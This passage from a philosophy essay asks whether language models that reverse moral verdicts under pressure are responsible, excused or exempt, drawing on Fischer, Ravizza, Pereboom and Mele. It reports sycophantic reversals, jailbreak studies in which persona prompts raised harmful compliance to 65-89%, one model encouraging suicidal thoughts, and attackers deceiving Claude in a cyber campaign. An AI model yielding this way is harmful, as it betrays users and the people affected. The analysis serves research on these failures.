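An excuse presupposes that the agent is otherwise responsible, so the user's manipulation can't both excuse the model and show that it was never responsible. A defender could consistently argue that the model isn't a responsible agent, but that if it is, the user deceived it. Either claim would spare the model blame. But being deceived doesn't prove that the model isn't responsible, since a good forgery can also deceive a competent clerk.

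Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, makes a related distinction between a blameworthy agent, which breaks a norm it is committed to, and an incompetent system, which has no such commitment. A commitment in this sense includes being prepared to accept criticism and do better. He also notes, citing Dennett and Caruso, that a driver who pleads incompetence may avoid a speeding fine but lose their licence. Similarly, if a developer argues that nobody could expect its model to resist manipulation, that is also a reason not to let the model manage people's bank accounts.

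How easily an agent gives way helps us decide between excuse and exemption. A five-year-old may open the door to anyone who claims to know their mother. We don't look for a separate excuse each time, because we never expected the child to guard the door. A model that reverses its verdict for anyone who writes "you are wrong" resembles the child, at least under this kind of pressure. A model that withstands ordinary attempts but falls for an elaborate deception is more like the man with the forged letter.

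The pushback experiments are a better guide to general susceptibility than jailbreaks that attackers chose because they worked. They suggest that some models are close to the child's position and others are not. Susceptibility can also be limited to certain situations. We may hold a twelve-year-old responsible for hitting their brother but not for signing a contract, and a model might likewise deserve an exemption for only some decisions.

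### Deception, flattery and threats

A clerk who releases a medical file because of forged papers is blameless if the forgery was good and they made the usual checks. This is *non-culpable ignorance*. If the clerk didn't look at the signature, their ignorance is partly their own fault and excuses much less.

When a user falsely says that the partner asked for help, the model is in a similar position but often has no way to check. This doesn't always make its ignorance blameless. A clerk who can't verify a document can decline to act on it, and should if a mistake would be serious. It may be reasonable to believe the user when they want to read one message for an address, but not when they want to move the partner's savings. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that attackers misled the company's model Claude about the purpose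 of its work. A human contractor in Claude's place would have a good excuse only if nothing in the work should have made them suspicious.

The user could also lie about the model's past answers, and the prompts in Wang and Koch's trials included false claims of this kind. This resembles gaslighting, in which the manipulator makes someone doubt their own judgment. A model without access to earlier conversations has a better excuse than a person for believing the claim, but not for treating a bare report of its earlier answer as decisive.

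We could test whether deception explains a reversal by telling the model the truth afterwards. If the model helped because it believed the partner had asked, it should withdraw its help when it learns that the partner hadn't, and perhaps suggest that the user tell the partner. But a model that agrees with everyone would also withdraw its help, so we would need a comparison in which the user offers an irrelevant correction, such as that the partner called on Tuesday rather than Monday. The model should change its answer only for the relevant correction.

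An official who grants a permit because the applicant praised his wisdom has very little excuse. He knew what the permit was for, and he could have enjoyed the compliment and still refused. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation doesn't normally deprive people of the ability to make choices, and this case supports her. The applicant is to blame for the flattery, but flattery is still not a good reason to grant a permit.

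Bare disagreement, like flattery, leaves the model with all the information about the case that it had before. So if the model is otherwise a responsible agent, a reversal after "you are wrong" is among the hardest to excuse. If its training has left it unable to resist simple repetition in general, however, then it isn't a fit target of blame for such reversals at all, which goes further than excusing one reversal.

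Duress is different because a person under threat may know what they are doing. A cashier who empties the till for a gunman is neither deceived nor confused. We excuse them because we couldn't reasonably expect anyone to refuse, or we may think they did the right thing, since money matters less than a life, and so don't need an excuse.

A user might threaten to have the model deleted unless it helps with the phone. This would be duress only if deletion is bad for the model, or if the model at least cares about avoiding it, and neither is clear. A credible threat to hurt someone else, such as the partner, gives the model a moral reason to consider giving in even if deletion doesn't matter to it, and its reversal may be justified. If the threat is a bluff, how we should judge the reversal depends on whether the model had good grounds to believe the threat.

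### Implanted values

People can usually correct a false belief when they learn the facts, but it is harder to say what happens when a manipulator changes their values. Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann loves her work and does it twelve hours a day. Beth is just as talented but values many other things more, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

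Ann and Beth now have the same relevant values and capacities, but Mele concludes that only Ann is autonomous, because their histories differ. Beth's approval of her new life doesn't make her autonomous, since she judges it by the values that the brainwashers gave her. For the same reason, a model's statement that it endorses its values would be weak evidence that those values are its own.

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation more ambitiously, to argue against *compatibilism*, the view that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* gives the general form of such arguments, roughly as follows.

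1. An agent whom someone manipulates in a certain way isn't responsible, even if they meet all the conditions that compatibilists propose.
2. There is no relevant difference between this agent and one whose acts ordinary causes determine.
3. So an agent whose acts ordinary causes determine isn't responsible either.

Pereboom supports the second premise with four cases in which Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. In each, Plum satisfies the compatibilist conditions, including moderate reasons-responsiveness. The last column gives a rough counterpart for a model.

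| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | A rough counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists intervene just before he decides | A user's jailbreak |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | A developer deliberately designing its values |
| 3 | His household and community trained him strictly | Training on people's approval of its replies |
| 4 | Ordinary causes determine his character and choice | Tendencies learned from text that nobody chose for this purpose |

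Most people think Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. Pereboom argues that no difference between neighbouring cases is large enough to make him responsible in one but not in the next. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible even in Case 4, because factors beyond his control determine what he does in every case. Pereboom means responsibility in the *basic desert* sense, in which a wrongdoer deserves blame just for having knowingly done wrong, whatever good the blame might do.

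Fischer's reply is what Michael McKenna calls *soft-line*, because it accepts that Plum isn't responsible in some cases but holds that he is in others. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom reports that Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible in Case 2, despite the neuroscientists' design, but that direct interference with Plum's brain means the reasoning isn't his own. Pereboom replies that in his latest version of Case 1, Plum owns his reasoning as much as he does in Case 2. If so, Fischer should treat both cases alike.

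A related example of Mele's helps explain why Fischer accepts design. A goddess, Diana, creates a fertilised egg so that the resulting person, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Fischer compares Ernie with someone who develops from an identical egg conceived in the usual way. If the two live through the same events and deliberate in the same way, it is hard to see why Diana's plan should give Ernie less control over the act. This seems right about control, but it is less clear that her plan should make no difference to how much we blame him.

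McKenna defends a *hard-line* reply, which accepts that the cases are alike but questions whether Plum lacks responsibility in any of them. He starts with Case 4, where it isn't obvious that an ordinary person lacks responsibility. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, it isn't obvious that Plum lacks it in Case 1 either. Pereboom responds that people who are undecided about Case 4 should be willing to learn from their reaction to Case 1. But McKenna can say that they should be equally willing to reconsider that reaction, so neither side seems to have much advantage.

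These replies have different consequences for models. On Fischer's view, a jailbreak could excuse a model for one act if it replaces the model's usual way of reaching an answer, but the model's training need not exempt it from responsibility. On McKenna's view, a jailbroken model is not automatically excused if it still meets the conditions for responsibility. On Pereboom's view, no agent whose actions are causally determined deserves blame in the basic sense, so training gives models no exemption that people lack. None of this shows that any model is responsible, because Pereboom stipulates that Plum meets the compatibilist conditions, and whether a model meets them is a separate question.

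### Whether post-training is manipulation

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot might not be responsible even if engineers gave it consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. Their argument relies on Mele's view that an agent's history matters to whether it is responsible. A robot needs an initial goal, or it would have no motivation to act or learn. Its designers have to supply that goal, and the robot can't get rid of it. Learning doesn't solve the problem, because the original goal determines what the robot learns.

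Hakli and Mäkelä use another of Mele's examples to answer the objection that a robot starts with no values for its designers to override. In the example, a devil creates an agent who already has certain values and can't give them up. The devil hasn't bypassed any earlier capacity for self-control, but Mele still regards the values as *compelled*.

People don't choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that what matters is how something determines an agent's character. They describe a man who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, but later has a crisis, rejects nearly everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could change this way.

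This reply has a weakness, because Hakli and Mäkelä also accept that a compelled value need not come from an agent. A baby doesn't choose to dislike pain or want attention. It can't get rid of these attitudes, and they influence much of what it later learns. If an inescapable starting goal undermines responsibility, it should undermine people's too. Hakli and Mäkelä could say that people can eventually reject more of what they started with than a model can, but that is a difference of degree, and engineers might reduce it.

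Their argument also needs some adjustment for language models. They treat the *reward function*, which scores a robot's behaviour during training, as something like a desire. But a finished chatbot doesn't normally receive a score during a conversation. Its training scores explain why it has certain tendencies, but they don't show that it wants a high score.

The model can't permanently get rid of those tendencies by reflecting on them, since its weights normally stay the same whatever it concludes. Mele is concerned with values like these, which an agent can't give up. But when a model abandons its verdict after one objection, that suggests the opposite problem within a conversation, which is that the model can't keep its verdict.

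Post-training doesn't fit accounts of everyday manipulation very well. Developers can change a model's weights without deceiving or nagging it. They do change it without giving it reasons, but it is doubtful that this bypasses its capacity to reason, because post-training helps create whatever capacity it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes everyday manipulation from *global* manipulation, which programs or reprograms most of someone's mental states, and post-training is closer to the global kind.

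Whether the model then resembles Beth or Ernie depends on what values it already had. Beth had developed her values through years of reflection. Before post-training, a model seems to have no settled values to replace, since it will imitate almost any writer. This makes ordinary post-training more like Ernie's design than Beth's brainwashing. Retraining a finished model to drop its objections would be closer to what the dean did, if the model had values in the first place.

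If post-training does prevent a model's values from being its own, the original verdict is no more the model's own than the reversed one. Post-training made the model likely to say that reading the messages is wrong. On a common explanation of sycophancy, it also made the model likely to say "you're right" after an objection. We can't treat the first response as the model's real view and the second as a product of its training when training shaped both.

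We also can't say that a jailbreak frees the model's true self from the developer's restrictions. Beth had an earlier self that the brainwashers took away, but a model has no comparable one. The original verdict may still be correct, and the developer may have good reason to protect it, but that doesn't make it more the model's own than the reversed one. If the argument from training succeeds, it supports an exemption, so the model deserves neither credit for refusing to help nor blame for helping.

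### Blame for users and developers

A user who lies to get instructions for unlocking the phone is to blame for the lie and for reading the messages. They would have invaded the partner's privacy just as much if the model had helped when they first asked. A sincere user who says "you are wrong" four times does nothing wrong by disagreeing, but may still be to blame if they then read the messages.

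The developer didn't intend the model to help, but may have been careless. Some philosophers trace an algorithm's manipulation of its users to designers who took too little care to prevent it. We could apply the same standard to developers of models that users can manipulate. How much blame a developer deserves depends on what it could have foreseen and what precautions were available. After so many published tests of sycophancy, a developer could hardly claim that nobody expected its model to give in to repeated disagreement. It has a better excuse if the model gives in to a new attack that experts took months to find.

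Many philosophers worry about *responsibility gaps*, in which a machine causes harm but nobody is a fitting target of blame. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that such gaps arise but denies that they are unique to AI. She thinks the people and agendas behind AI systems matter more morally than how opaque and hard to control those systems are. This is a good reason to examine developers' decisions, but it isn't evidence that models can't be responsible, since she assumes from the start that they can't be.

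Blaming the user or the developer doesn't settle whether the model is to blame, excused or exempt, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided among everyone involved. A burglar is no less guilty because the locksmith fitted a bad lock. If a bank lets an untrained clerk approve large transfers and a fraudster deceives the clerk, we can blame both the bank and the fraudster. The clerk may still have been careless, or may have a complete excuse. If a parent leaves a five-year-old to answer the door and a thief talks his way in, we can blame the parent and the thief, but the child is exempt. The user and the developer may be equally to blame whether the model is more like the clerk or the child.

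## Whether reversals count against guidance control

The experiments described so far suggest a simple argument that models lack the control that moral responsibility requires.

1. Language models often reverse moral judgments in response to things that aren't reasons.
2. A mechanism that often does this is not moderately reasons-responsive.
3. Guidance control requires a moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.
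4. So language models lack guidance control over their moral judgments.

The third premise is part of Fischer and Ravizza's definition. The first is true of some models and false of others, so at best the argument applies to the models that yield. The second is less obvious than it sounds, because a mechanism can respond to reasons and also react to things that aren't reasons, and the definition of moderate reasons-responsiveness sets no explicit limit on how it reacts to non-reasons.

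### What the definition leaves out

Both halves of the definition, receptivity and reactivity, concern scenarios where there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, so the definition doesn't cover what the agent does when nothing relevant has changed.

Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50 and would have refused to pay more than $200. They would also have refused if the seller had sneezed. Refusing because of a sneeze is silly, but they still understand prices, and if the seller doesn't sneeze, we would hold them responsible for buying the ticket. They are also responsible under the definition.

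Fischer and Ravizza exclude mechanisms that react only to irrelevant things. In the notes to a 2005 paper, McKenna imagines a woman who would have acted differently towards a man only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap, singing a Beatles song or smelling of garlic. McKenna calls this pattern perverse, and adding more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't improve it. A model that reversed its verdict only when told "you are wrong" would fail in the same way. But the example doesn't settle what to think of a model that also reverses in response to the partner's request.

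Fischer and Ravizza's way of checking whether a pattern is understandable may help here. They imagine a sane and reasonable person interviewing the agent. If the ticket buyer tells the interviewer that a sneeze makes the music worse, they have mistaken something irrelevant for a reason, and we should start to doubt their grasp of what counts against buying a ticket. If they say "I know it doesn't matter, but it puts me off", their grasp seems intact. In the same way, a model that treats repetition as showing that the messages aren't private has a defect in receptivity. A model that gives way without treating repetition as relevant may not. So the second premise is plausible for mechanisms that regularly mistake non-reasons for reasons, and doubtful for the rest. (Interviewing the model won't reliably tell us which kind it is, since models often deny that a cue affected them.)

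### Three imaginary models

Suppose we test three models on many moral questions. In half the conversations, the user gives a good reason to change the verdict, such as the partner's request. In the other half, the user only disagrees. The last column shows how many of the conversations where the model kept its verdict included a good reason to change it.

| Model | Reverses with a good reason | Reverses without one | Difference | Good reason present when the model stands firm |
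|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 14% |
| Y | 45% | 40% | 5 points | 48% |
| Z | 5% | 2% | 3 points | 49% |

X nearly always changes its verdict when it should, while a good reason makes little difference to Y. An experiment that uses only bare disagreement will give them the same score, because it never tests how they respond to a good reason. The second premise would count against both, because both often reverse for no reason.

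The same experiment would rank Z far above the other two, but Z also ignores 95% of the good reasons. When Z stands firm, the chance that the user gave it a good reason to change is 49%, compared with 50% before it answered, so its firmness is almost no evidence of whether there was a good reason. X's firmness is much stronger evidence, since the user gave a good reason in only 14% of the conversations where X stood firm.

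A single summary figure can hide this, so we need both rates to see how a model responds to reasons. Dividing the first rate by the second, much as Kim and Flanigan do in their measure of selectivity, gives 2.25 for X, about 1.1 for Y and 2.5 for Z. Z scores highest because it reverses so rarely without a reason that a few justified reversals produce a high ratio.

A company might still prefer Z. If only one objection in ten comes with a good reason, Z responds correctly 89% of the time and X only 63%. Z is then the more reliable product, but mainly because its users rarely give good reasons for their objections.

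The rates don't show whether these models meet Fischer and Ravizza's standard, either. If a good reason never prevents a reversal that would otherwise have happened, it determines whether the model reverses in 50% of X's conversations, 5% of Y's and 3% of Z's. Weak reactivity requires a model to respond to a good reason in only one scenario, so all three could meet the standard if these differences aren't noise.

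Receptivity depends on which kinds of reasons a model reverses for, and an overall rate can hide this. Suppose one in twelve of the good reasons concerns consent. If Y always reverses for those and treats every other reason like a bare objection, it will reverse in 45% of the conversations with a good reason. It would then understand consent very well but no other kind of reason. Y could also reach 45% by responding haphazardly to every kind of reason. We would have to break the rate down by kind of reason to distinguish these cases.

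### Stricter requirements

Critics have long argued that Fischer and Ravizza's conditions are too weak, so a stricter version might support the second premise. Mele's example of Fred, whose agoraphobia would keep him indoors unless there were a raging fire, suggests that reacting in one far-fetched scenario isn't enough for reactivity. McKenna proposes a stronger condition, though he acknowledges that it is hard to say how strong it should be. It might exclude a model that gives in to a pleading user unless the user announces a murder. But it wouldn't exclude X, which responds to nine good reasons in ten. The stronger condition requires more responses to reasons but, like the original, sets no limit on responses to anything else.

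Coates and Swenson treat responsiveness as a matter of degree. In their example, two friends fail to fetch someone from the airport. Marcia is depressed, and Thomas wants to watch one of his favourite films on television. They think Thomas is more responsible because it would have taken much less to get him to go. To measure how reactive an agent is, they look at the nearest scenario in which it acts on a sufficient reason. The more similar that scenario is to what actually happened, the more reactive the agent is. X does well by this measure, since a sentence about the partner's request is usually enough to change its verdict. Its unjustified reversals don't lower its score, because scenarios without a sufficient reason don't count.

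However, those reversals could make X less receptive. Coates and Swenson hold that receptivity varies with the range of reasons an agent recognises and with how understandable the pattern is. They compare 14-year-old Alexandra with 37-year-old Davis, who have each robbed a shop. Either would have stopped if they had known about security cameras, so they are about equally reactive. But young teenagers tend to apply moral reasons in a less principled way than adults, which makes Alexandra less responsible. A model that treats consent as decisive until someone objects three times also applies a moral reason in an unprincipled way.

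This suggests a better second premise, that a mechanism which often reverses for non-reasons is *less* reasons-responsive than it would otherwise be. The argument then shows only that such models have less control than they might have, and they could still have enough to be responsible.

Carolina Sartorio's theory looks more promising for the original argument. In *Causation and Free Will*, she argues that only the actual causes of our actions matter to our freedom, and that these causes include the absence of reasons to act differently. In *Replies to critics*, she describes Randy, a conscientious driver who moves off when the light turns green. He responds both to the light and to the absence of fire-engine sirens and of cars about to run the red light. Similarly, a model that responds well to reasons should condemn reading the messages partly because the partner hasn't asked the user to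 read them. If the model approves after hearing "you are wrong", it seems insensitive to this absence, because the partner still hasn't asked.

But the model's original verdict may have depended on both the absence of a request and the absence of an objection. If Randy would also have waited for a pigeon to cross the road on the far side of town, that would be odd, but he would still be responding to the absence of sirens when he moved off. So Sartorio's requirement doesn't count against the model's original verdict.

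A reversal may count against guidance control of the reversed answer. The objection that caused "it is fine" was not a reason, and the missing request did not prevent that answer. The answer might still have depended on the absence of some stronger reason, for instance if the model would have kept its original judgment on learning that the user planned to blackmail the partner. If no such reason would have prevented the reversal, then neither reasons nor their absence explain the answer, and on Sartorio's view it was not free. That is plausible for this one answer, but it doesn't follow that the model lacks control over its other answers.

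Sartorio's theory also raises a problem for the way we have been testing models. If only actual causes matter, it is unclear why we should care what the model would have told a different user. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* replies that an agent's responsiveness gives us information about the causes of the act, even when the agent doesn't display it. For example, if the model would have stood firm on hearing that the user planned blackmail, the absence of such a plan helps explain why it gave way. So either theory gives us reason to vary the prompt.

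Todd and Tognazzini propose a different addition. Their character Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He recognises that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he can't recognise that yours is. His mechanism seems to meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, yet it seems wrong to hold him responsible for the slap. Todd and Tognazzini therefore require that the agent be able to recognise the reason that actually exists in the situation.

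A model that reverses will often pass this test, since it may have cited the partner's lack of consent one message earlier. Unless that answer was a fluke or the pressure replaced the mechanism, the model could recognise the reason it later disregarded. A model more like Tony would respect everyone's privacy except that of married people. It would say from the start that reading a spouse's messages is fine and never change its answer, so an experiment on reversals would count it as consistent.

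Todd and Tognazzini also ask whether Tony's blind spot makes his whole pattern of recognition too strange to count as receptive. They answer that this would wrongly clear him of responsibility for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason. The same objection applies to the second premise. If giving in to repeated objections disqualified the whole mechanism, a model would lack control even over a sound answer to a user who had never objected. It makes more sense to count the failure only against the model's control under that kind of pressure. But we can do so only if we can infer little about the model's ordinary answers from its answers under pressure, which depends on whether the same mechanism produces both.

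### What the mechanism is

The simplest proposal is that the mechanism is the model's weights, but the example of the spiked drink suggests that this is too broad. On this proposal, the same mechanism produces every answer, so a reversal under any kind of pressure is evidence about every answer, and good responses are equally general evidence in the model's favour.

If the mechanism is instead the weights together with the whole conversation, it is too narrow. A model receives new reasons through the conversation, so each new reason would create a new mechanism, and no model could respond to any reason.

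We could hold only the pressure fixed, as Coates and Swenson do with Marcia's depression. For a model, we could keep the three objections in the conversation and add either the partner's request or the plan for blackmail. If the model still treats the two cases differently, the pressure has biased its judgment but hasn't destroyed its ability to respond to reasons.

The mechanism may also be the character that post-training gives the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure how far a model has moved from that character. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer questions in up to 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. They averaged each model's internal states across these roles and subtracted that average from the model's average state when it answered as itself. The difference is a direction in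 the model's internal states, and an answer's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages in which the user disclosed emotional vulnerability were among those that led to answers furthest from that character. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged thoughts of suicide. So in the private messages case, the user's sleeplessness may affect the model's character as well as give it a fact to consider.

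Changes of character also seem to contribute to jailbreaks. When prompted to play someone likely to comply, the models gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of harmful requests, compared with at most 4.5% without such a prompt. Steering their internal states back towards the assistant character made harmful answers less common. In Qwen and Llama, Lu and colleagues also prevented the internal state from moving too far from its typical position. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of other abilities, but the researchers chose the best of many settings, so the true reduction may be slightly smaller.

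These prompts don't necessarily replace the mechanism. The content of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next answer, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous answer. The model's character therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on how the conversation had already changed it. If a request for a checklist restores the assistant character, a single mechanism that adapts to its input is a more natural explanation than a second mechanism that has taken over.

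Distance from the assistant is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Some of the measured drift may reflect the topic, since conversations about grief and about code differ in many ways besides the model's character. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether bare disagreement, such as "you are wrong", makes a model drift at all.

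If a jailbreak replaces the mechanism, the resulting reversal is little evidence about the model's ordinary answers, and its ordinary refusals are little evidence about its control while it plays a demon. If the mechanism stays the same, the reversal counts against the ordinary answers, and the refusals count in favour of the jailbroken model. We can't credit the model with its refusals and attribute its reversals to another mechanism just because we prefer the refusals.

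Fischer and Ravizza's appeal to clear intuitions does little to prevent this kind of special pleading. McKenna mentions a possible standard based on how morally competent people interpret one another's actions, but we have much less practice interpreting language models. It would be more useful to check whether the same reasons still have the same effects. If the partner's request and the blackmail plan affect the model's answers as much when it plays a character as when it doesn't, we have little reason to think there is a new mechanism. An ordinary sentence like "you are wrong" is especially unlikely to create one, so reversals after bare disagreement probably count to some extent against the model's ordinary judgments.

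### Whether a model takes responsibility

Guidance control also requires ownership, and a model's apology under pressure is poor evidence that it has taken responsibility for anything. If a model apologises after 90% of objections to its mistakes and 90% of objections to its correct answers, its apology is no evidence that it has recognised a mistake.

The model's apologies would be better evidence if it made them only when it had done something wrong and then acted accordingly. For example, it might apologise for explaining how to get past the phone's lock, decline to help with the partner's email, and still maintain that reading the messages is wrong. This would show that the apology was connected with the model's later choices, but not that the model has the beliefs about itself that Fischer and Ravizza require.

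A model's denial of responsibility doesn't settle whether it has guidance control either. Fischer and Ravizza discuss another of Mele's characters, Phil, who has become convinced that determinism rules out moral responsibility. Phil now regards responsibility as a useful myth, but he doesn't think that he or anyone else is out of control. He may well guide his actions as effectively as before, so it would be awkward to say that he lost guidance control by changing his mind about philosophy. A model that calls itself "just a program" may likewise have more or less control than that description implies, and it's also unclear whether the sentence expresses any belief.

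Experiments can easily change what models say about themselves. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from. It replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered its internal state away from the assistant persona, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The second answer is false, but neither answer is much evidence about whether the model sees itself as an agent.

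It is also unclear what would have to take responsibility. In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, the blogger timfduffy leans towards holding the instance responsible, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, because instances share little or no memory and only a loose identity. Blaming one instance for another's choice would be like blaming a person for what their counterpart did in another branch of a quantum multiverse, at least if the branches separated long ago.

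This fits badly with Fischer's account of ownership as the gradual result of moral education. The girl who broke her brother's toy can remember it the next time she is angry with him. An instance of a model usually lasts for one conversation, so it must either take responsibility very quickly or inherit that attitude from training. If the responsible agent is instead the model that persists across conversations, training might serve as its moral education. But that model usually can't recall giving anyone instructions for unlocking a phone, so it can't answer for it unless somebody shows it the transcript.

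### People yield too

People also act wrongly in response to things that aren't good reasons. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know this. If they hesitated, the experimenter responded with scripted prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". In the best-known version, 26 of the 40 participants continued to the highest voltage.

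The prompts did not make the shocks any more acceptable. *Situationism* in psychology holds that situational features like these influence people much more than we expect, and often more than their character does. If a mechanism that is swayed by such features isn't moderately reasons-responsive, a great many ordinary people may lack guidance control. Most of us don't believe they lack it, which is a reason to reject the second premise.

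Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from these experiments. Dana Nelkin argues that they threaten responsibility mainly if they cast doubt on people's ability to act for good reasons, not just because they cast doubt on stable character. Manuel Vargas holds that the capacities responsibility requires depend partly on circumstances, so someone may have them in one setting and lack them in another. McKenna and Brandon Warmke are more optimistic that accounts like Fischer and Ravizza's can accommodate the findings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, Michele Moody-Adams cites Milgram in arguing against excusing people who took part in slavery. She thinks the experiments help show how readily ordinary people choose to be cruel, and that we shouldn't assume their culture left them unable to avoid cruelty.

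However, we should be careful about comparing Milgram's figures with those for models. Each participant took part only once, so 65% is the share of people who obeyed to the end, not how often any one of them would have obeyed. Perhaps 26 of the 40 participants would have obeyed nearly every time and the other 14 hardly ever. Experiments on models usually test the same system hundreds or thousands of times, so we can learn much more from them about one mechanism.

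Milgram's participants also had some reason to trust the experimenter, who appeared to be a scientist and might have known that the shocks were safe. Far fewer obeyed to the end when he gave his instructions by telephone. Their obedience followed a bad but understandable pattern. A model that reverses for any user who says "you are wrong" is more like a person who would give the shocks because a passer-by told them to.

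The comparison works better for more ordinary failures. Some people express a belief mainly because it marks them as members of a group, and keep it despite strong evidence against it, but we rarely conclude that they have no control over what they say. People with addictions often relapse after deciding to stop, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence that many avoid drugs when a police officer is beside them, or turn them down in return for a modest reward. This suggests that their desires aren't irresistible, although there is still serious dispute about whether their control is impaired. Similarly, if a model often gives in to pleading but refuses once it learns about the blackmail plan, its frequent failures are compatible with some control.

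These comparisons show that if people have guidance control despite yielding to non-reasons, we can't deny it to models just because they yield too. This doesn't establish that models have guidance control, and someone could instead conclude that people have less of it than they like to think.

### Views on which reversals matter less

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that a model would not be morally responsible even if it reversed its verdicts whenever there was a good reason and only then. In his view, responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments. Such an agent must be able to regard its actions as its own and must have *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning that its thoughts are about things for the agent itself and not only for those who interpret it.

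Keshet illustrates this with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way. If it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer, because they learn statistical relations between words and have no independent access to what the words refer to. They also don't choose their answers, since random sampling gives an agent no more authorship than a coin toss.

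He is right about sampling. A model whose verdict changes at random is not responding to reasons, and a theory of control shouldn't give it credit for the change. His description of training is less convincing, because he says models sample only after training has finished. That is true of the first stage, but in post-training, developers often adjust the weights according to how well the model's own answers score. A model trained this way has learned from the results of its own answers as well as from other people's text, though this doesn't prove that the words mean anything to it.

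Keshet accepts that responsibility may be compatible with determinism, but says that models would still fail Fischer and Ravizza's test because statistical correlations govern their behaviour and they don't recognise reasons as reasons. This could mean that models' answers show no orderly sensitivity to reasons, an empirical claim that a model like X could refute. It could also mean that nothing without intrinsic intentionality can recognise a reason, however orderly its answers. He seems to mean the second, in which case reversals are irrelevant and his argument depends entirely on his account of intentionality.

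But one of Keshet's own examples is a kind of reversal. He describes a model that says people ought to keep their promises and later, in another context, justifies breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. We could ask the model to reconcile them, since "ought to keep promises" and "may break this one" are often consistent. If inconsistent answers are evidence that a model has no commitments, consistent answers should be some evidence that it has them.

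Reversals matter more to one argument in Dai's *Beyond Personhood* (2024). Dai borrows three conditions for responsibility from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit: an agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. Dai allows that AI systems may be able to represent complex moral judgments but doubts that they have the required control, because judging that one option is better doesn't guarantee being able to take it. A jailbroken model that complies with a request while still representing it as harmful gives some support to this doubt. Dai also discusses a view on which agents must act from their own desires, and thinks it rules out AI systems altogether.

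The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example suggesting that control alone may not be enough to deserve praise. A program that plays Space Invaders pursues its goal with the kind of flexibility that many philosophers regard as central to control, but nobody thinks it deserves praise for saving the Earth's cities. It may lack a moral sense, long-term projects, consciousness or the power to revise its aims. Reversals could matter even if consciousness is what is missing. One reason philosophers give for requiring consciousness is that it makes information available throughout the mind, so that the agent can respond to a wide range of reasons. If that is why consciousness matters, a model that stops considering consent as soon as a user objects may lack something important, whether or not it is conscious.

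timfduffy, who thinks models can deserve praise and blame, holds that they easily meet the requirement of responding to reasons, because whether an argument convinces them depends on how strong it is. The evidence for this is mixed at best, since the rated quality of the arguments explained little in Wang and Koch's trials. timfduffy does allow that a jailbreak may make a model less accountable, as some impairments do for people.

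But timfduffy's case depends less on what models deserve than on whether holding them responsible would lead them to make better choices. timfduffy recommends persuading models that they are moral agents, without rewarding or punishing them on that basis. We could test this by telling a model that it is responsible for its verdicts and measuring how often it reverses them with and without a good reason. If only its unjustified reversals became rarer, the advice would have made it more responsive to reasons. If both kinds became equally rare, the advice would have made X more like Z.
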